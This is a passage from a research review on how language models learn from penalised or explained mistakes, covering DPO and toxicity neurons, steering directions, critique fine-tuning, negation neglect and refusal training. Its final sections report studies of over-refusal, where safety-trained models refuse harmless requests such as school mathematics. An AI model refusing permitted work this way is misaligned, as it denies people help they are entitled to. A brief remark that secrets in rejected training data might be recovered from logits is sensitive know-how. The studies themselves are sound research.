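The toxic neurons account for about a quarter of the effect in the model Lee and colleagues studied, and for very little in Llama and Gemma. To explain the rest, Yang and colleagues calculated $m_i \langle v_i, w\rangle$, the amount each neuron writes along the probe direction $w$. DPO reduced this amount for 52 to 58 percent of neurons and increased it for the others, leaving a net reduction.

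The neurons that reduced toxicity fall into four groups, because a neuron's output can point toward or away from toxicity and its activation can be positive or negative. If a neuron's output has an alignment of 0.5 with the probe and its activation falls from 0.30 to 0.28, its contribution to toxicity falls by 0.01. The contribution of a neuron with an alignment of −0.5 falls by the same amount if its activation rises from −0.10 to −0.08. Lee and colleagues had looked only at neurons with positive activations whose outputs point toward toxicity. In GPT-2 Medium, those make up just 7 percent of the neurons that reduced toxicity.

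Patching all four groups reduced toxicity at least as much as DPO did in GPT-2 and Mistral, and almost as much in the other two models. Some reduction was inevitable because Yang and colleagues had chosen neurons that moved away from toxicity. In a stronger test that used no information from the trained models, they took the 55 percent of neurons most aligned with the probe and changed each activation by 1 percent in the direction that reduced toxicity. This lowered toxicity at least as much as DPO did in all four models, though the models' continuations of Wikipedia sentences matched the originals slightly less well.

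They then replaced the probe with a direction calculated from only ten words (five swear words and "hello", "thanks", "friend", "peace" and "welcome"). After the same small changes to 60 percent of neurons, the toxicity scores were 0.238 for GPT-2, 0.258 for Llama, 0.216 for Gemma and 0.162 for Mistral. The scores for GPT-2 and Llama are slightly worse than DPO's, and those for Gemma and Mistral are better. A model can therefore achieve much of the improvement on this measure just by moving away from rude vocabulary.

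The training data did little to make the models learn more than that. A probe guided the rejected continuations, and the tokens closest to it are almost all swear words, so vocabulary alone would have distinguished the rejected continuation from the preferred one in many pairs. Neither study separately measured politely worded insults, which would show whether DPO had also reduced hostility.

Both studies also identified toxic neurons by comparing them with a single probe direction, although toxicity may have several dimensions. Lee and colleagues split the output vectors of 128 toxic neurons into separate directions. One promoted mainly swear words and another sexual terms. When Yang and colleagues sorted GPT-2's neurons by three such directions, many pointed toward toxicity along one and away from it along another, so the four groups no longer had clear boundaries. *GloSS over Toxicity*,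 a 2025 follow-up, uses a toxic subspace, which can contain several directions.

Both groups suggest that the changes are small and widespread because DPO discourages the model from drifting from the frozen copy. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* offers another reason. When the preferred and rejected answers depend on the same parameters in the same way, their gradients cancel, so each pair substantially changes relatively few parameters. In experiments with GPT-2, DPO interfered with other tasks up to 35 times less than supervised fine-tuning did. We would therefore expect training on the difference between two answers to produce a small change, whether that difference is the real error or a matter of style.

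### One direction for every prompt?

If DPO mostly makes small shifts away from toxicity, its whole effect might be to add the same vector to the activations every time. Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) claim this is true of DPO in general, and conclude that it teaches models "what to say, not what to believe".

Their derivation starts, like the analysis by Razin and colleagues, from the logit formula $z_v = \langle W_v, h\rangle$, where $h$ is the final list of activations. For two possible next tokens after the same text, the softmax denominator cancels, which leaves

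$$\log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x) = \langle W_{y^+} - W_{y^-},\; h\rangle$$

Training widens this gap by moving $h$ in the direction $W_{y^+} - W_{y^-}$, which can also cause likelihood displacement. Raina and colleagues then looked for a direction shared across prompts in a 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained with DPO on two chat datasets. For each new prompt, they calculated how training had shifted the final activations and compared the direction of this shift with that of the average shift over all prompts. The cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are identical and 0 when they are at right angles, was mostly between 0.92 and 0.96. Subtracting the average shift from the trained model's activations made it behave almost as it had before DPO.

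Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026), in *MetaSteer*, repeat the derivation and point out its limits. For longer answers, it holds exactly only at the position where the two answers first differ. At a later position $t$, the model has read different text in each answer and has different activations, $h_t^+$ and $h_t^-$. The difference between the two log-probabilities is then

$$\langle W_{y_t^+}, h_t^+\rangle - \langle W_{y_t^-}, h_t^-\rangle - \log\frac{Z(h_t^+)}{Z(h_t^-)}$$

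where $Z$ is the softmax denominator. The denominators no longer cancel, and no single direction can be factored out. A pair of long answers may differ at hundreds of such positions.

Even for single tokens, the direction depends on the pair. If two solutions to Alice's problem first differ at the minus sign, the formula gives the direction from "+" to "−", but it gives a different direction for two chat replies that begin "Sorry" and "Sure". Nothing in the algebra makes these directions similar. The claim that DPO adds one shared direction therefore depends on the measurements, which come mainly from one model and general chat data. Training on such data may change the tone of almost every reply, which could easily produce a similar shift for every prompt.

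Jafari and colleagues found that a single direction fits some learned changes better than others. They used DPO to train small additions to the attention layers, the parts of the network that combine information from different tokens. These additions can shift the activations differently in each context. For each of 150 concepts, they compared the average shift with a single direction calculated from contrasting examples. The two agreed well for broad changes, such as switching to another language or output format, and less well for more context-dependent changes, such as framing an argument. A poor match with this direction doesn't rule out a different single direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) suggests that one direction represents a behaviour well when the differences between individual pairs of examples point the same way. *Kernelized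 Activation Steering* (2026) cites evidence that some concepts lie along curves, which a single direction can only approximate.

A shared direction wouldn't show that the learning was shallow, either, because cosine similarity ignores the size of a shift. A model could move its activations a long way for a harmful request and hardly at all in the same direction for a harmless one, and the two shifts would still have a similarity of 1. Only their size would distinguish the two requests. Raina and colleagues' formula allows for this by multiplying the shared direction by a number that depends on the prompt. But subtracting one fixed shift reversed most of DPO's effect, which suggests that the size didn't vary much in their experiment.

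Raina and colleagues also treat the concentration of the change in one direction as a sign of superficial alignment. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) tested a related idea on the model's weights. DPO changed the weights in the same directions, and with the same concentration, when the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected answers in half of the pairs, so that the data no longer favoured either kind of answer. Fine-tuning on scrambled text produced the most concentrated change of all. These results concern weights rather than activations, so they don't contradict the measurements by Raina and colleagues, but they do show that concentration alone is weak evidence of what a model has learned.

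*DSPA* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. The features that distinguished preferred from rejected answers mostly concerned style and the organisation of the text. A model whose activations shift along these features may write in the preferred manner without having learned what made the rejected answers worse.

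### A signal for being on the right track

A model might represent internally that an answer is wrong even while writing it. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked for such a signal in Qwen3-8B. They used 300 artificial conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", and receives only +1 or −1 as feedback. In the first paragraph after the player discovers the rule, they compared the model's average activations before and after the words that satisfied the rule. The difference between these averages is a direction that they call the value axis.

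The signal along this axis also differed between text before and after success for 25 rules that the researchers hadn't used to construct the axis. In competition mathematics, the signal was higher when the model considered its answer correct, and it dropped just before the model wrote "Wait" and changed its approach. Steering the model toward low values made it reconsider more often, and steering it toward high values had the opposite effect.

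Jiang and colleagues then used DPO to give 50 copies of the model arbitrary preferences. Each copy learned to choose one word, such as "accordion", from a list of four or five. On new lists, the copies chose their word 88 percent of the time on average, up from 27 percent before training. The researchers also placed each option in the model's response and measured the signal on it. The preferred word had the highest signal in 21 percent of cases before training, which is close to chance, and in 36.2 percent afterwards.

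The change appeared only in the model's own response. In ten of the copies, the share rose from 24.1 to 35.9 percent when the word was in the response, but only from 19.3 to 20.2 percent when the same word was in the user's prompt. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the axis tracks the model's confidence in what it is doing, not how desirable a word is. A second axis compared whole paragraphs before and after the first positive feedback. Its signal for the preferred word rose in both the response and the prompt, so DPO did change how the model represents the word in a prompt.

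Ten further copies were trained on reversed pairs so that the model learned to avoid a word. The avoided word then had the lowest signal in 27.3 percent of cases, up from 21.9 percent. The effect carried over to programming. A copy that had learned to avoid "kite" wrote more comments when instructed to use "kite" in its variable names than when instructed to use "wagon". Using a preferred word made the programs shorter, with fewer comments.

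In this experiment, the signal marks what training rewarded or penalised. It can't be a sense of error, because rejection lowered it even though there is nothing wrong with "kite" and the training pairs contained no mistakes. The signal probably isn't what makes the model choose a word either, since the copies picked their word far more often than the signal ranked it first.

The signal along the same axis was usually higher for correct programs than for versions with bugs. But it distinguished correct programs more clearly from versions in which the researchers had only shortened the variable names to single letters. Those versions are harder to read but still work, so the signal seems to depend partly on whether code looks right.

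A similar experiment with Alice's apples could separate the two explanations. After training a model on many rejected sign errors, researchers could measure the signal on "5 + 1 = 6" in stories where the friend takes an apple and in stories where the friend brings one. The signal would fall in both if it marked past penalties, but only when the friend takes an apple if it tracked errors. A signal that tracked errors would also fall when the model wrote the same mistake in other words. Jiang and colleagues didn't run such a test, and they studied the effects of DPO only in Qwen3-8B.

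The difference between response and prompt also matters for recognising other people's mistakes. If rejection changed only the value axis, a model might hesitate after its own sign error but get no better at finding one in a pupil's solution.

### Passwords that appeared only in penalised text

The toxicity studies showed that a model can keep an ability it acquired before the penalty. Roger (2023), in *Large Language Models Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text*, asked whether a model can also acquire knowledge from the penalised text itself. The experiment used random passwords because a model can't know them in advance. Each password had 16 tokens drawn from a set of 26.

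Roger trained Pythia-160M, a small language model, in three phases. In the first, it learned to write random passwords after the word "regular". In the second, Roger applied DPO, still after "regular", with new random passwords as the preferred answers and 2,560 fixed passwords, each appearing 60 times, as the rejected ones. The model could learn to avoid the fixed passwords only by memorising them, because nothing else distinguished them from the random ones. Roger froze the second half of the network during this phase so that the model could still use the stored passwords in other contexts.

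In the third phase, the model learned to write 95 percent of the fixed passwords after the word "reverse", while DPO continued to penalise all the fixed passwords after "regular". The test used the remaining 128 passwords, which the model had only ever seen as rejected answers.

After "reverse", the model gave the tokens of these 128 passwords a probability of about 4.3 percent per token, 13 percent higher than the 3.8 percent expected by chance. Over 16 tokens, this makes a typical password about seven times as likely as it would be by chance. That is still about one chance in $6 \times 10^{21}$, so nobody could have obtained a password by asking for it. The increase was consistent across eight runs, however, and did not appear for new random passwords.

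The result depended on favourable conditions. Roger measured it at the point in the third phase where the model gave the test passwords the highest probability. It appeared only in some Pythia models, and only when fewer than a quarter of the fixed passwords were reserved for the test. It also required both the two prefixes and freezing half of the network. The third phase rewarded the model for writing thousands of other penalised passwords, and the model evidently extended this reversal, weakly, to passwords it had never been rewarded for writing.

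The experiment shows that a penalty can teach a model what to avoid in enough detail for the model to reproduce some of it elsewhere. There was no reason behind the penalty for the model to learn, since the fixed passwords had no fault that the random ones lacked. The same would apply to a real secret, such as a leaked password or a security flaw, that developers included in the training data as a rejected answer. Roger points out that a user who can see the logits might recover such a secret directly by looking for tokens with abnormally low probabilities.

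## Does explaining a mistake teach more than rejecting it?

Unlike Roger's penalised passwords, most real mistakes have a cause that somebody could often write down. For Alice's apples, a teacher could write, "Giving an apple away leaves fewer, so the last step should be 5 − 1." This explanation gives the reason for the mistake and the correct step, which a negative update leaves out, but a developer still has to decide how the model should learn from it.

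To train a model with explanations, developers often put a wrong solution in the prompt and train the model to imitate the critique or corrected solution that follows. This often doesn't directly change how likely the model is to produce the wrong solution, whereas imitating that solution would make it more likely and penalizing it would make it less likely.

Researchers have mostly compared explaining mistakes with imitating right answers, or with reinforcement learning that also rewards right attempts. To compare explanation fairly with rejection alone, they would train two copies of a model on the same wrong solutions, one only to make those solutions less likely and the other to learn from explanations as well. Most of the existing work is on mathematics and code, although developers also use explained refusals in safety training.

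### Training a model to write critiques

Wang, Yue and Chen (2025), in *Critique Fine-Tuning*, took 50,000 questions and answers from WebInstruct, a collection from educational and quiz websites. About two thirds of the collection is mathematics, and many of the answers are wrong. GPT-4o wrote a critique of each answer, and the model learned to write the critique $c$ after reading the question $x$ and the answer $y$, by minimising

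$$-\log \pi_\theta(c \mid x, y)$$

The answer is only part of the input, so the loss doesn't directly push it up or down. In the tests, the model answered new questions without writing any critiques. The table gives its average accuracy on six mathematics tests, in percent, next to three kinds of imitation:

| Text the model learned to write | DeepSeek-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
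| (before training) | 20.3 | 37.4 | 37.8 |
| The original answers | 16.1 | 20.2 | 35.1 |
| Original answers that GPT-4o judged correct | 21.8 | 38.2 | 40.4 |
| GPT-4o's own answers | 24.0 | 36.8 | 50.4 |
| GPT-4o's critiques of the original answers | 27.5 | 48.6 | 57.1 |

Critiques tend to be longer than answers, so the model might simply have learned from more text. Wang, Yue and Chen repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with critiques about as long as ordinary answers. The model averaged 55.2 percent, compared with 50.4 percent when it was trained to imitate GPT-4o's answers. The strength of the teacher doesn't explain the gain either. Training on critiques by GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model, gave 52.0 percent, slightly more than training on GPT-4o's answers.

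In a sample of 50 critiques, about 20 percent missed errors, objected to correct steps or explained a problem imprecisely. GPT-4o also judged about 56 percent of the original answers to be correct, so those critiques confirmed an answer instead of explaining a mistake. Some of the benefit may come from learning to check any solution step by step, even a correct one. The experiment had no copy of the model trained only by penalising wrong answers, so it shows that training on critiques worked better than imitation, but not whether it works better than rejection.

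*Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) removed the outside teacher. Four models wrote critiques of their own solutions, and the researchers kept those that were correct according to the known answers. For comparison, the same models also learned from an equal number of their own correct solutions. Averaged over four tests, the models scored 0.8 to 2.6 points higher when they learned from critiques than when they learned from correct solutions. Critiques seem to help even without new knowledge from a stronger model, but the effect is much smaller than with it.

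### One correction with three different critiques

Kapusuzoglu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement*, trained models to use critiques instead of writing them. The model first answers a question, giving $y'$. A larger model then writes a critique $c$ and a corrected answer $\hat y$, and training minimises

$$-\log \pi_\theta(\hat y \mid x, y', c)$$

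In the tests, the model receives only the question. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, average accuracy on five mathematics tests rose from 41.3 to 46.9 percent. Imitating the larger model's answers gave 43.7 percent. Learning to write the same model's critiques gave only 41.5 percent, which weakens the case for critique fine-tuning.

Learning to write critiques from GPT-4o's examples also made the model worse at following precise instructions. Its score on IFEval, which tests this ability, fell from 76.9 to 55.6 percent. Wang, Yue and Chen had reported a rise on the same test, from 26.6 to 33.5 percent. The starting points probably explain the difference, since their model had received no instruction training and had little of this ability to lose.

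The most informative experiment varied only the text of the critique. On about 10,000 problems, three versions of the model received the same wrong or right first answers and learned to write the same corrected ones. One version read relevant critiques. Another read real critiques that belonged to other problems, and a third read the same generic sentence every time. The table gives average accuracy over three runs:

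| Text in place of the critique | MATH-500 | AMC23 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant critique | 55.5 | 31.7 | 12.2 |
| Critique of another problem | 53.3 | 18.3 | 6.7 |
| Fixed generic sentence | 54.0 | 26.7 | 7.8 |

The order of the results suggests that the model used the content of the critiques during training, and that the content helped only when it fitted the mistake. If the extra text helped only by making the prompt longer or announcing that something might be wrong, all three versions should have scored about the same. If the critiques had no effect, those from other problems would have been harmless, but they did worse than the generic sentence on every test.

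The differences are small, however. The advantage of relevant critiques over the generic sentence is about two of the 40 problems on AMC23 and one or two of the 30 on AIME 2024. On MATH-500 it is 1.5 points, and the scores varied by about half a point between runs.

It is also unclear why seeing a critique during training helps a model that won't see one later. A relevant critique makes the corrected answer easier to predict, and Kapusuzoglu and colleagues found that it made the gradients 27 percent smaller. The model still learned more, although one might expect it to rely on the critique and learn less from the correction itself.

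The results also don't show which parts of an explanation help. A relevant critique can locate the faulty step, give the reason and suggest the repair, but a shorter one that read "the third step is wrong" might have been almost as useful. Because every version trained the model to imitate a full correction, the results measure what a critique adds to a right answer, not how it compares with a penalty.

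### Finding the reason without being told

Models can sometimes work out why an answer is wrong without being given an explanation. In *No Need for Explanations*, Alazraki, Mozes and colleagues (2025) put eight worked examples into the prompts of seven language models, without training them. One type of prompt contained questions with only right answers. Another added a wrong answer to each question and an explanation of the error, written by GPT-4. The third included the wrong answers without the explanations.

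In one example, a box contains 4 bags of 20 cookies, and each cookie has 20 calories. The wrong answer correctly calculates 400 calories per bag, but divides by 4 and gets 100 for the box. The right answer multiplies 80 cookies by 20 calories and gets 1,600. A reader who sees both answers can easily find the faulty division.

The models solved new problems, corrected wrong solutions and judged whether solutions or single steps were right. The prompts without explanations beat those with explanations in 88 percent of the combinations of model, task and dataset. They scored higher by an average of 1.9 points for solving problems, 2.2 for correcting solutions and 6.2 for judging whole solutions. The prompts without explanations also beat prompts with fourteen right answers and no wrong ones in more than 80 percent of cases, although those prompts were about as long and covered more problems.

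Four people then rated the models' own explanations of whether new solutions were right, on a scale from 0 to 2. The average was 0.68 after prompts with right answers only, 1.01 after prompts with explained mistakes and 0.98 after prompts with unexplained ones. The models had evidently inferred something about the errors, though a score of about 1 only means "fair".

DPO uses the same kind of pair, but the model processes each answer separately and never reads the labels "incorrect" and "correct." When the pair is in a prompt, the model reads those labels and can compare the two answers line by line before it writes anything. Alazraki and colleagues left fine-tuning to future work, so their results show that a capable model can infer the reason from a pair in its prompt, but they don't show that training on the pair teaches the model that reason.

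### Turning feedback into scores for each token

Several methods from 2026 try to carry this ability over from the prompt to the parameters. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, let the model attempt a problem and collect written feedback $f$, such as an error message from a program. They then give the feedback to the same model and recalculate the probability of every token in its original attempt. Each possible token $v$ at position $t$ gets the score

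$$A_t(v) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Training raises the probability of tokens with positive scores and lowers the probability of those with negative ones. Suppose the feedback on Alice's problem is "she gave the apple away". After "so 5", this feedback might lower the probability of the plus sign from 0.60 to 0.05, for a score of −2.48, and raise that of the minus sign from 0.35 to 0.93, for a score of +0.98. In "3 + 2 = 5", it might change the probability of the plus sign only from 0.95 to 0.96, for a score of +0.01. GRPO would give every token of the attempt the same negative score.

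This method uses the explanation to determine where the penalty falls and which token should become more likely. It depends on the model's ability to use the feedback. With Qwen3-8B, accuracy on recent programming problems rose from 27.9 percent to 41.2 percent with GRPO and 48.8 percent with this method. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, it did worse than GRPO.

Hübotter and colleagues also averaged the scores over each attempt, so that every token in it received the same score. This removed the information about where the mistake was, but the method still beat GRPO. Separate scores for each token worked even better. Written feedback therefore helped both to judge whole attempts and to locate the errors in them.

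They also varied what the model read before it reassessed its attempt:

| Feedback | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| Error message or test result | 39.9% |
| A successful attempt of its own at the same problem | 42.6% |
| Both | 48.3% |
| Both, and the failed attempt | 44.5% |

In these runs, which were shorter than the main ones, the error message alone gave no clear advantage over GRPO. It worked best when combined with a right answer. GRPO also rewards successes, so this study too lacks a penalty-only comparison.

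Error messages have another advantage on hard problems. When every attempt fails, GRPO provides no training signal, but the messages may still differ and suggest a fix. On very hard programming problems, which the original model solved less than 3 percent of the time when given 64 attempts, training on the feedback took about a third as many attempts to find a solution as repeated sampling did.

The form of the explanation matters too. In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, Kara and Ersoy (2026) used the same type of training on a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters. On 30 test problems, the model answered correctly in 19.7 percent of attempts after GRPO, 30.6 percent after training with a reference solution as feedback, and 35.8 percent after training with a critique that followed the model's own steps. These figures are probably too high because each is the method's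 best score on the test problems at any point during training.

A reference solution often uses different notation or a different method. Reading one therefore led the model to assign lower probability to its own steps, even correct ones, so training penalised style as well as errors. The critique avoided this problem because it kept the correct steps word for word and replaced the first wrong one.

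Kara and Ersoy found that the critique had to stop copying before it reached the mistake. When the critique quoted the wrong step and then corrected it, the model gave that step a higher probability than before. They suggest that language models tend to continue a familiar passage the way they have just seen it continue, and that the correction comes too late to prevent this. When the critique only stated that a step was correct, without repeating it, the step became less likely.

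Training can sometimes locate a mistake without a written critique. *Self-Distillation Zero* (2026) turns a right-or-wrong verdict into scores for each token, using a version of the model that has learned to revise its answers. That version learned what a better answer looks like from successful revisions in earlier training. In one of the paper's examples, the scores single out the tokens connected with the mistake. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026), the model revises its answer after reading a critique, and training then teaches it to give answers like the revised one at the first attempt.

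*Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) studied models that judge other models' answers. It found that feedback had most of its effect at the positions in the judge's reasoning where the feedback most changed the judge's uncertainty. The effect there was 20 to 28 times as large as at neutral positions.

The scores can also be wrong. *AVSD* (2026) examined the tokens with the strongest scores in failed attempts. When the model had read only one kind of extra information, it raised some of these tokens when it should have lowered them. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) points out that a method that scores tokens one at a time can miss the later consequences of an early decision. For example, a plan may look reasonable in its first sentence but fail ten steps later.

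### Imitating solutions with wrong answers

The method by Hübotter and colleagues is mostly selective in how it treats a wrong attempt. Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026) used a much simpler method in *Learning from Mistakes*. They did the opposite of penalizing complete wrong solutions, using supervised fine-tuning to make them more likely, without adding any explanation or warning.

Qwen3-8B wrote long solutions to mathematics problems, and the researchers sorted them by whether the final answer was right. They trained five other models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, on either group or on both. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, for Qwen2.5-7B:

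| Solutions in training | Mathematics | General knowledge and reasoning | Planning and medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0 | 44.5 | 43.0 |
| Right final answers | 53.5 | 51.4 | 51.0 |
| Wrong final answers | 53.5 | 66.2 | 55.4 |
| Both | 52.7 | 65.6 | 55.2 |

In mathematics, the two groups were equally useful to this model. On unfamiliar tasks, wrong solutions worked better for all five models, by an average of 12.0 points in general knowledge and reasoning and 4.1 in planning and medicine. When Tian and colleagues instead trained models on solutions to general knowledge questions, wrong ones still worked better in other areas, but by only 2.0 points in mathematics and 1.4 in planning and medicine.

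A solution with a wrong final answer can contain a lot of good reasoning. An automatic classifier put 2,599 of the 3,660 wrong mathematics solutions in a category called "Evaluation System", 195 under logical errors and 27 under calculation errors. The category's name suggests that the problem was often in how the answer was assessed. Among the general knowledge solutions, where the advantage was smaller, almost half had logical errors. The benefit may therefore come more from the good reasoning in wrong solutions than from the mistakes.

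Tian and colleagues attribute the gains to variety. Models trained on wrong solutions learned them more slowly, spread their probability over more tokens and wrote words such as "maybe" and "wait" more often. The researchers think this prevents a model from settling on a narrow way of solving problems. Some of the difference also comes from damage done by the correct solutions. Llama-3.1-8B scored 66.5 percent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, before this training, 42.0 percent after training on correct mathematics solutions and 62.1 percent after training on wrong ones. A few thousand correct solutions probably didn't erase that much knowledge, so they may have changed how the model answers questions outside mathematics.

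This experiment didn't penalize any solutions, so it can't show what pushing down the same solutions would have done. But if those solutions contain reasoning worth imitating, penalizing every token would make that reasoning less likely too, as happened with the correct list of primes in the earlier GRPO example.

### Calling a claim false and teaching it anyway

Explaining a mistake can also fail when a model learns by imitating the explanation. In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on documents that contained a false claim and repeatedly warned that it was false. The model's measured belief in the claim rose from 2.5 to 88.6 percent. Without the warnings, it rose to 92.4 percent, so the warnings prevented only about 4 percent of the increase.

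The model treated the claim as false when the same documents appeared in its prompt, so it could interpret the warnings correctly. Like the prompts with unexplained mistakes, this shows how different putting a text in a model's prompt is from training the model on it.

The loss helps to explain why. If a document consists of a warning $w$ followed by a false statement $s$, its log-probability is

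$$\log \pi_\theta(w, s) = \log \pi_\theta(w) + \log \pi_\theta(s \mid w)$$

and fine-tuning raises both terms. The model becomes more likely to write the warning, and more likely to write the statement after it. Nothing in the loss lowers the statement's probability in other contexts, such as the answer to a question. Because the parameters are shared, the statement can easily become more likely there too. If every document carries a warning, the model also never has to distinguish between text with a warning and text without one. It can reduce the loss by making the statement more likely everywhere.

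A penalty on the false statement would push the model away from it without explaining why it is false. The documents with warnings do explain why, but training on them still pushes the model toward the statement. Training on critiques largely avoids this problem, because the wrong solution is in the prompt and the loss covers only the critique or the correction. If a critique quotes the mistake, some of the problem returns, because the model also learns to write the quoted words.

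Mayne and colleagues found that the effect extends from claims to behaviour, so a model can pick up a behaviour from training text that warns against it. Labelling an example "do not do this" therefore doesn't make it a negative example, because the model still learns to imitate it as long as the loss raises the example's probability.

The effect also depends on wording. Training on "The following is false: Alice has 6 apples" makes "Alice has 6 apples" more likely, because the false statement appears as a complete sentence. In "Alice does not have 6 apples", the denial is part of the sentence, so the model learns to write them together. "Alice has 4 apples, because she gave one away" should be safer still, since it gives the right answer and the reason without mentioning the wrong number.

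## What does this mean for correcting unsafe behaviour?

Developers also choose between rejecting and explaining when they train a model to decline harmful requests. They usually fine-tune it on such requests, each paired with a refusal. This raises the probability of the refusal, so it isn't strictly a negative update, but it also makes the harmful answer less likely. A stock refusal such as "Sorry, I can't help with that" gives the model as little information about why the harmful answer is wrong as a score of minus one would.

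### What remains when the harm is removed

The request "Can you help me create a fake testimonial video?" is harmful because of the word "fake", but training also pairs refusal with its harmless elements, such as asking for help and making a video. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, call these harmless elements refusal triggers and argue that they cause over-refusal, in which a model refuses harmless requests.

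To test this, they had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rewrite the harmful requests from a training set with as few changes as possible, until nothing harmful remained and it was willing to answer. A request about breaking into a locked filing cabinet and stealing documents became one about opening a filing cabinet legally. GPT-4o then wrote looser versions, and the loosest was only about how to obtain documents safely from an office.

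The table shows the percentage of these harmless requests that a Llama-3 model refused. Xue and colleagues started from an "uncensored" version, which refused very little before training:

| Harmless request | Before training | Trained on refusals only | Trained on refusals and ordinary instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request with the harm removed | 3.6 | 100.0 | 71.4 |
| The same content, reworded | 3.2 | 100.0 | 70.6 |
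| One detail dropped | 3.2 | 99.6 | 64.3 |
| Several details dropped | 2.0 | 96.4 | 45.4 |

The middle column is weak evidence, since a model trained only on refusals may refuse anything. In the last column, the model refused less often as the requests became less similar to the training data. Rewording alone changed the refusal rate by less than one point. The model had apparently linked refusal to subjects such as offices and documents more than to exact words, so a test for particular words would have missed the problem.

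Xue and colleagues also compared activations, using a Llama-2 model trained on refusals only. For each everyday request in a set, they found the most similar refusal triggers and averaged the cosine similarity over the upper layers. The requests that the model refused were closer to the triggers than those it answered. This fits their explanation, but each trigger also resembles the harmful request it came from, so the refused requests may have been closer to the harmful requests too. The comparison can't show which similarity explains the refusals.

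Their remedy is to put the triggers into the training data with helpful answers. A trigger is a near miss in Winston's sense, because it resembles a harmful request in almost everything except the harm. The next table compares 248 such examples with about 22,000 ordinary instructions, each combined with training on harmful requests. The figures are percentages for the same Llama-3 model:

| Test | Before training | Fine-tuning, ordinary instructions | Fine-tuning, triggers | Reinforcement learning, ordinary instructions | Reinforcement learning, triggers |
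|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday requests refused | 5.0 | 57.2 | 21.1 | 6.7 | 4.4 |
| School mathematics refused | 0.0 | 95.8 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Difficult harmless look-alikes refused | 16.8 | 99.9 | 59.2 | 98.5 | 57.1 |
| Harmful requests answered (SORRY-Bench) | 85.7 | 1.4 | 8.0 | 8.2 | 25.3 |

After fine-tuning with ordinary instructions, the model refused almost every school mathematics problem. Xue and colleagues attribute the improvement on technical questions to words such as "inject" and "drop", which sound dangerous in other contexts. That explanation fits database queries better than arithmetic. A simpler explanation is that the harmful requests and the ordinary instructions came from different collections, so the model could tell them apart by style and refuse whatever didn't look like an ordinary instruction. The triggers would make this shortcut useless, because they are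 written like the harmful requests. That would also explain how 248 examples could work better than 22,000.

Of these experiments, the reinforcement learning runs come closest to testing penalties. The model wrote its own answers, and a rule-based check scored them for harm. This training caused no over-refusal in mathematics and very little on everyday requests, but with ordinary instructions the model still refused nearly all the difficult look-alikes. Scoring the model's own answers evidently didn't teach it to tell these look-alikes from harmful requests. Adding the triggers reduced these refusals to 57.1 percent, still more than three times the starting rate, and the model answered more harmful requests. The scores also rewarded acceptable answers, so the runs don't show the effect of penalties alone.

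The near misses had to be close. When Xue and colleagues fine-tuned the model with triggers that had lost a detail, it refused 54.6 percent of everyday requests instead of 21.1 percent, and answered 3.5 percent of harmful requests instead of 8.0 percent. A model that had learned to recognise harm could answer fewer harmful requests without refusing so many more everyday ones.

### Requests that the model represents alike

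In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how refusal spreads during training. They fine-tuned three models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. The two larger models then responded safely to more than 90 percent of harmful requests, and the smallest to more than 75 percent. But the models also refused more than 20 percent of harmless requests that looked harmful. Refusals of both kinds of request rose together throughout training. For part of the run, the smallest model assigned a probability of about 10 percent to refusing even ordinary requests, such as one about how hurricanes form, although it still answered them.

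To explain this, Lu and colleagues use a formula from Ren and Sutherland's work on learning dynamics. When a model trains on prompt $x$, the log-probabilities of its answers to another prompt $x'$ change by approximately

$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x') \approx -\eta\,\mathcal{A}(x')\,\mathcal{K}(x',x)\,\mathcal{G}(x,y), \qquad \mathcal{K}(x',x) = \nabla_\theta z(x')\,\nabla_\theta z(x)^{\top}$$

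Here $\mathcal{G}$ is the push that training gives to the logits for $x$, and $\mathcal{A}$ converts changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities. The middle term, $\mathcal{K}$, measures how strongly the logits for the two prompts depend on the same parameters in the same way. When $\mathcal{K}$ is large, teaching the model to refuse $x$ also teaches it to refuse $x'$. Lu and colleagues applied this to the first token of the answer, which largely determines whether a model refuses. They found that $\mathcal{K}$ was high between harmful requests and harmless look-alikes, and that ordinary refusal training hardly changed it.

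Lu and colleagues therefore added a stage before refusal training. It uses contrastive training to push apart the activations of harmful requests and harmless look-alikes in a middle layer, pushing hardest on the pairs that the model separates worst. The later layers stay frozen, and the model doesn't learn any answers. They proved that, under several simplifying assumptions, making the activations less similar also lowers an upper bound on $\mathcal{K}$. They used 500 harmful requests and 250 look-alikes, with no explanation of what made the harmful ones harmful.

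After both stages, Qwen2.5-7B answered 71 percent of the harmless look-alikes in OR-Bench, compared with 34 percent after refusal training alone. It responded safely to 94 percent of harmful requests, down from 95. When look-alikes were put into the fine-tuning data instead, the model answered 53 percent of those in OR-Bench. For Llama-3-8B, the extra stage raised the share of OR-Bench look-alikes answered from 59 to 85 percent, while safe responses to harmful requests fell from 93 to 91 percent.

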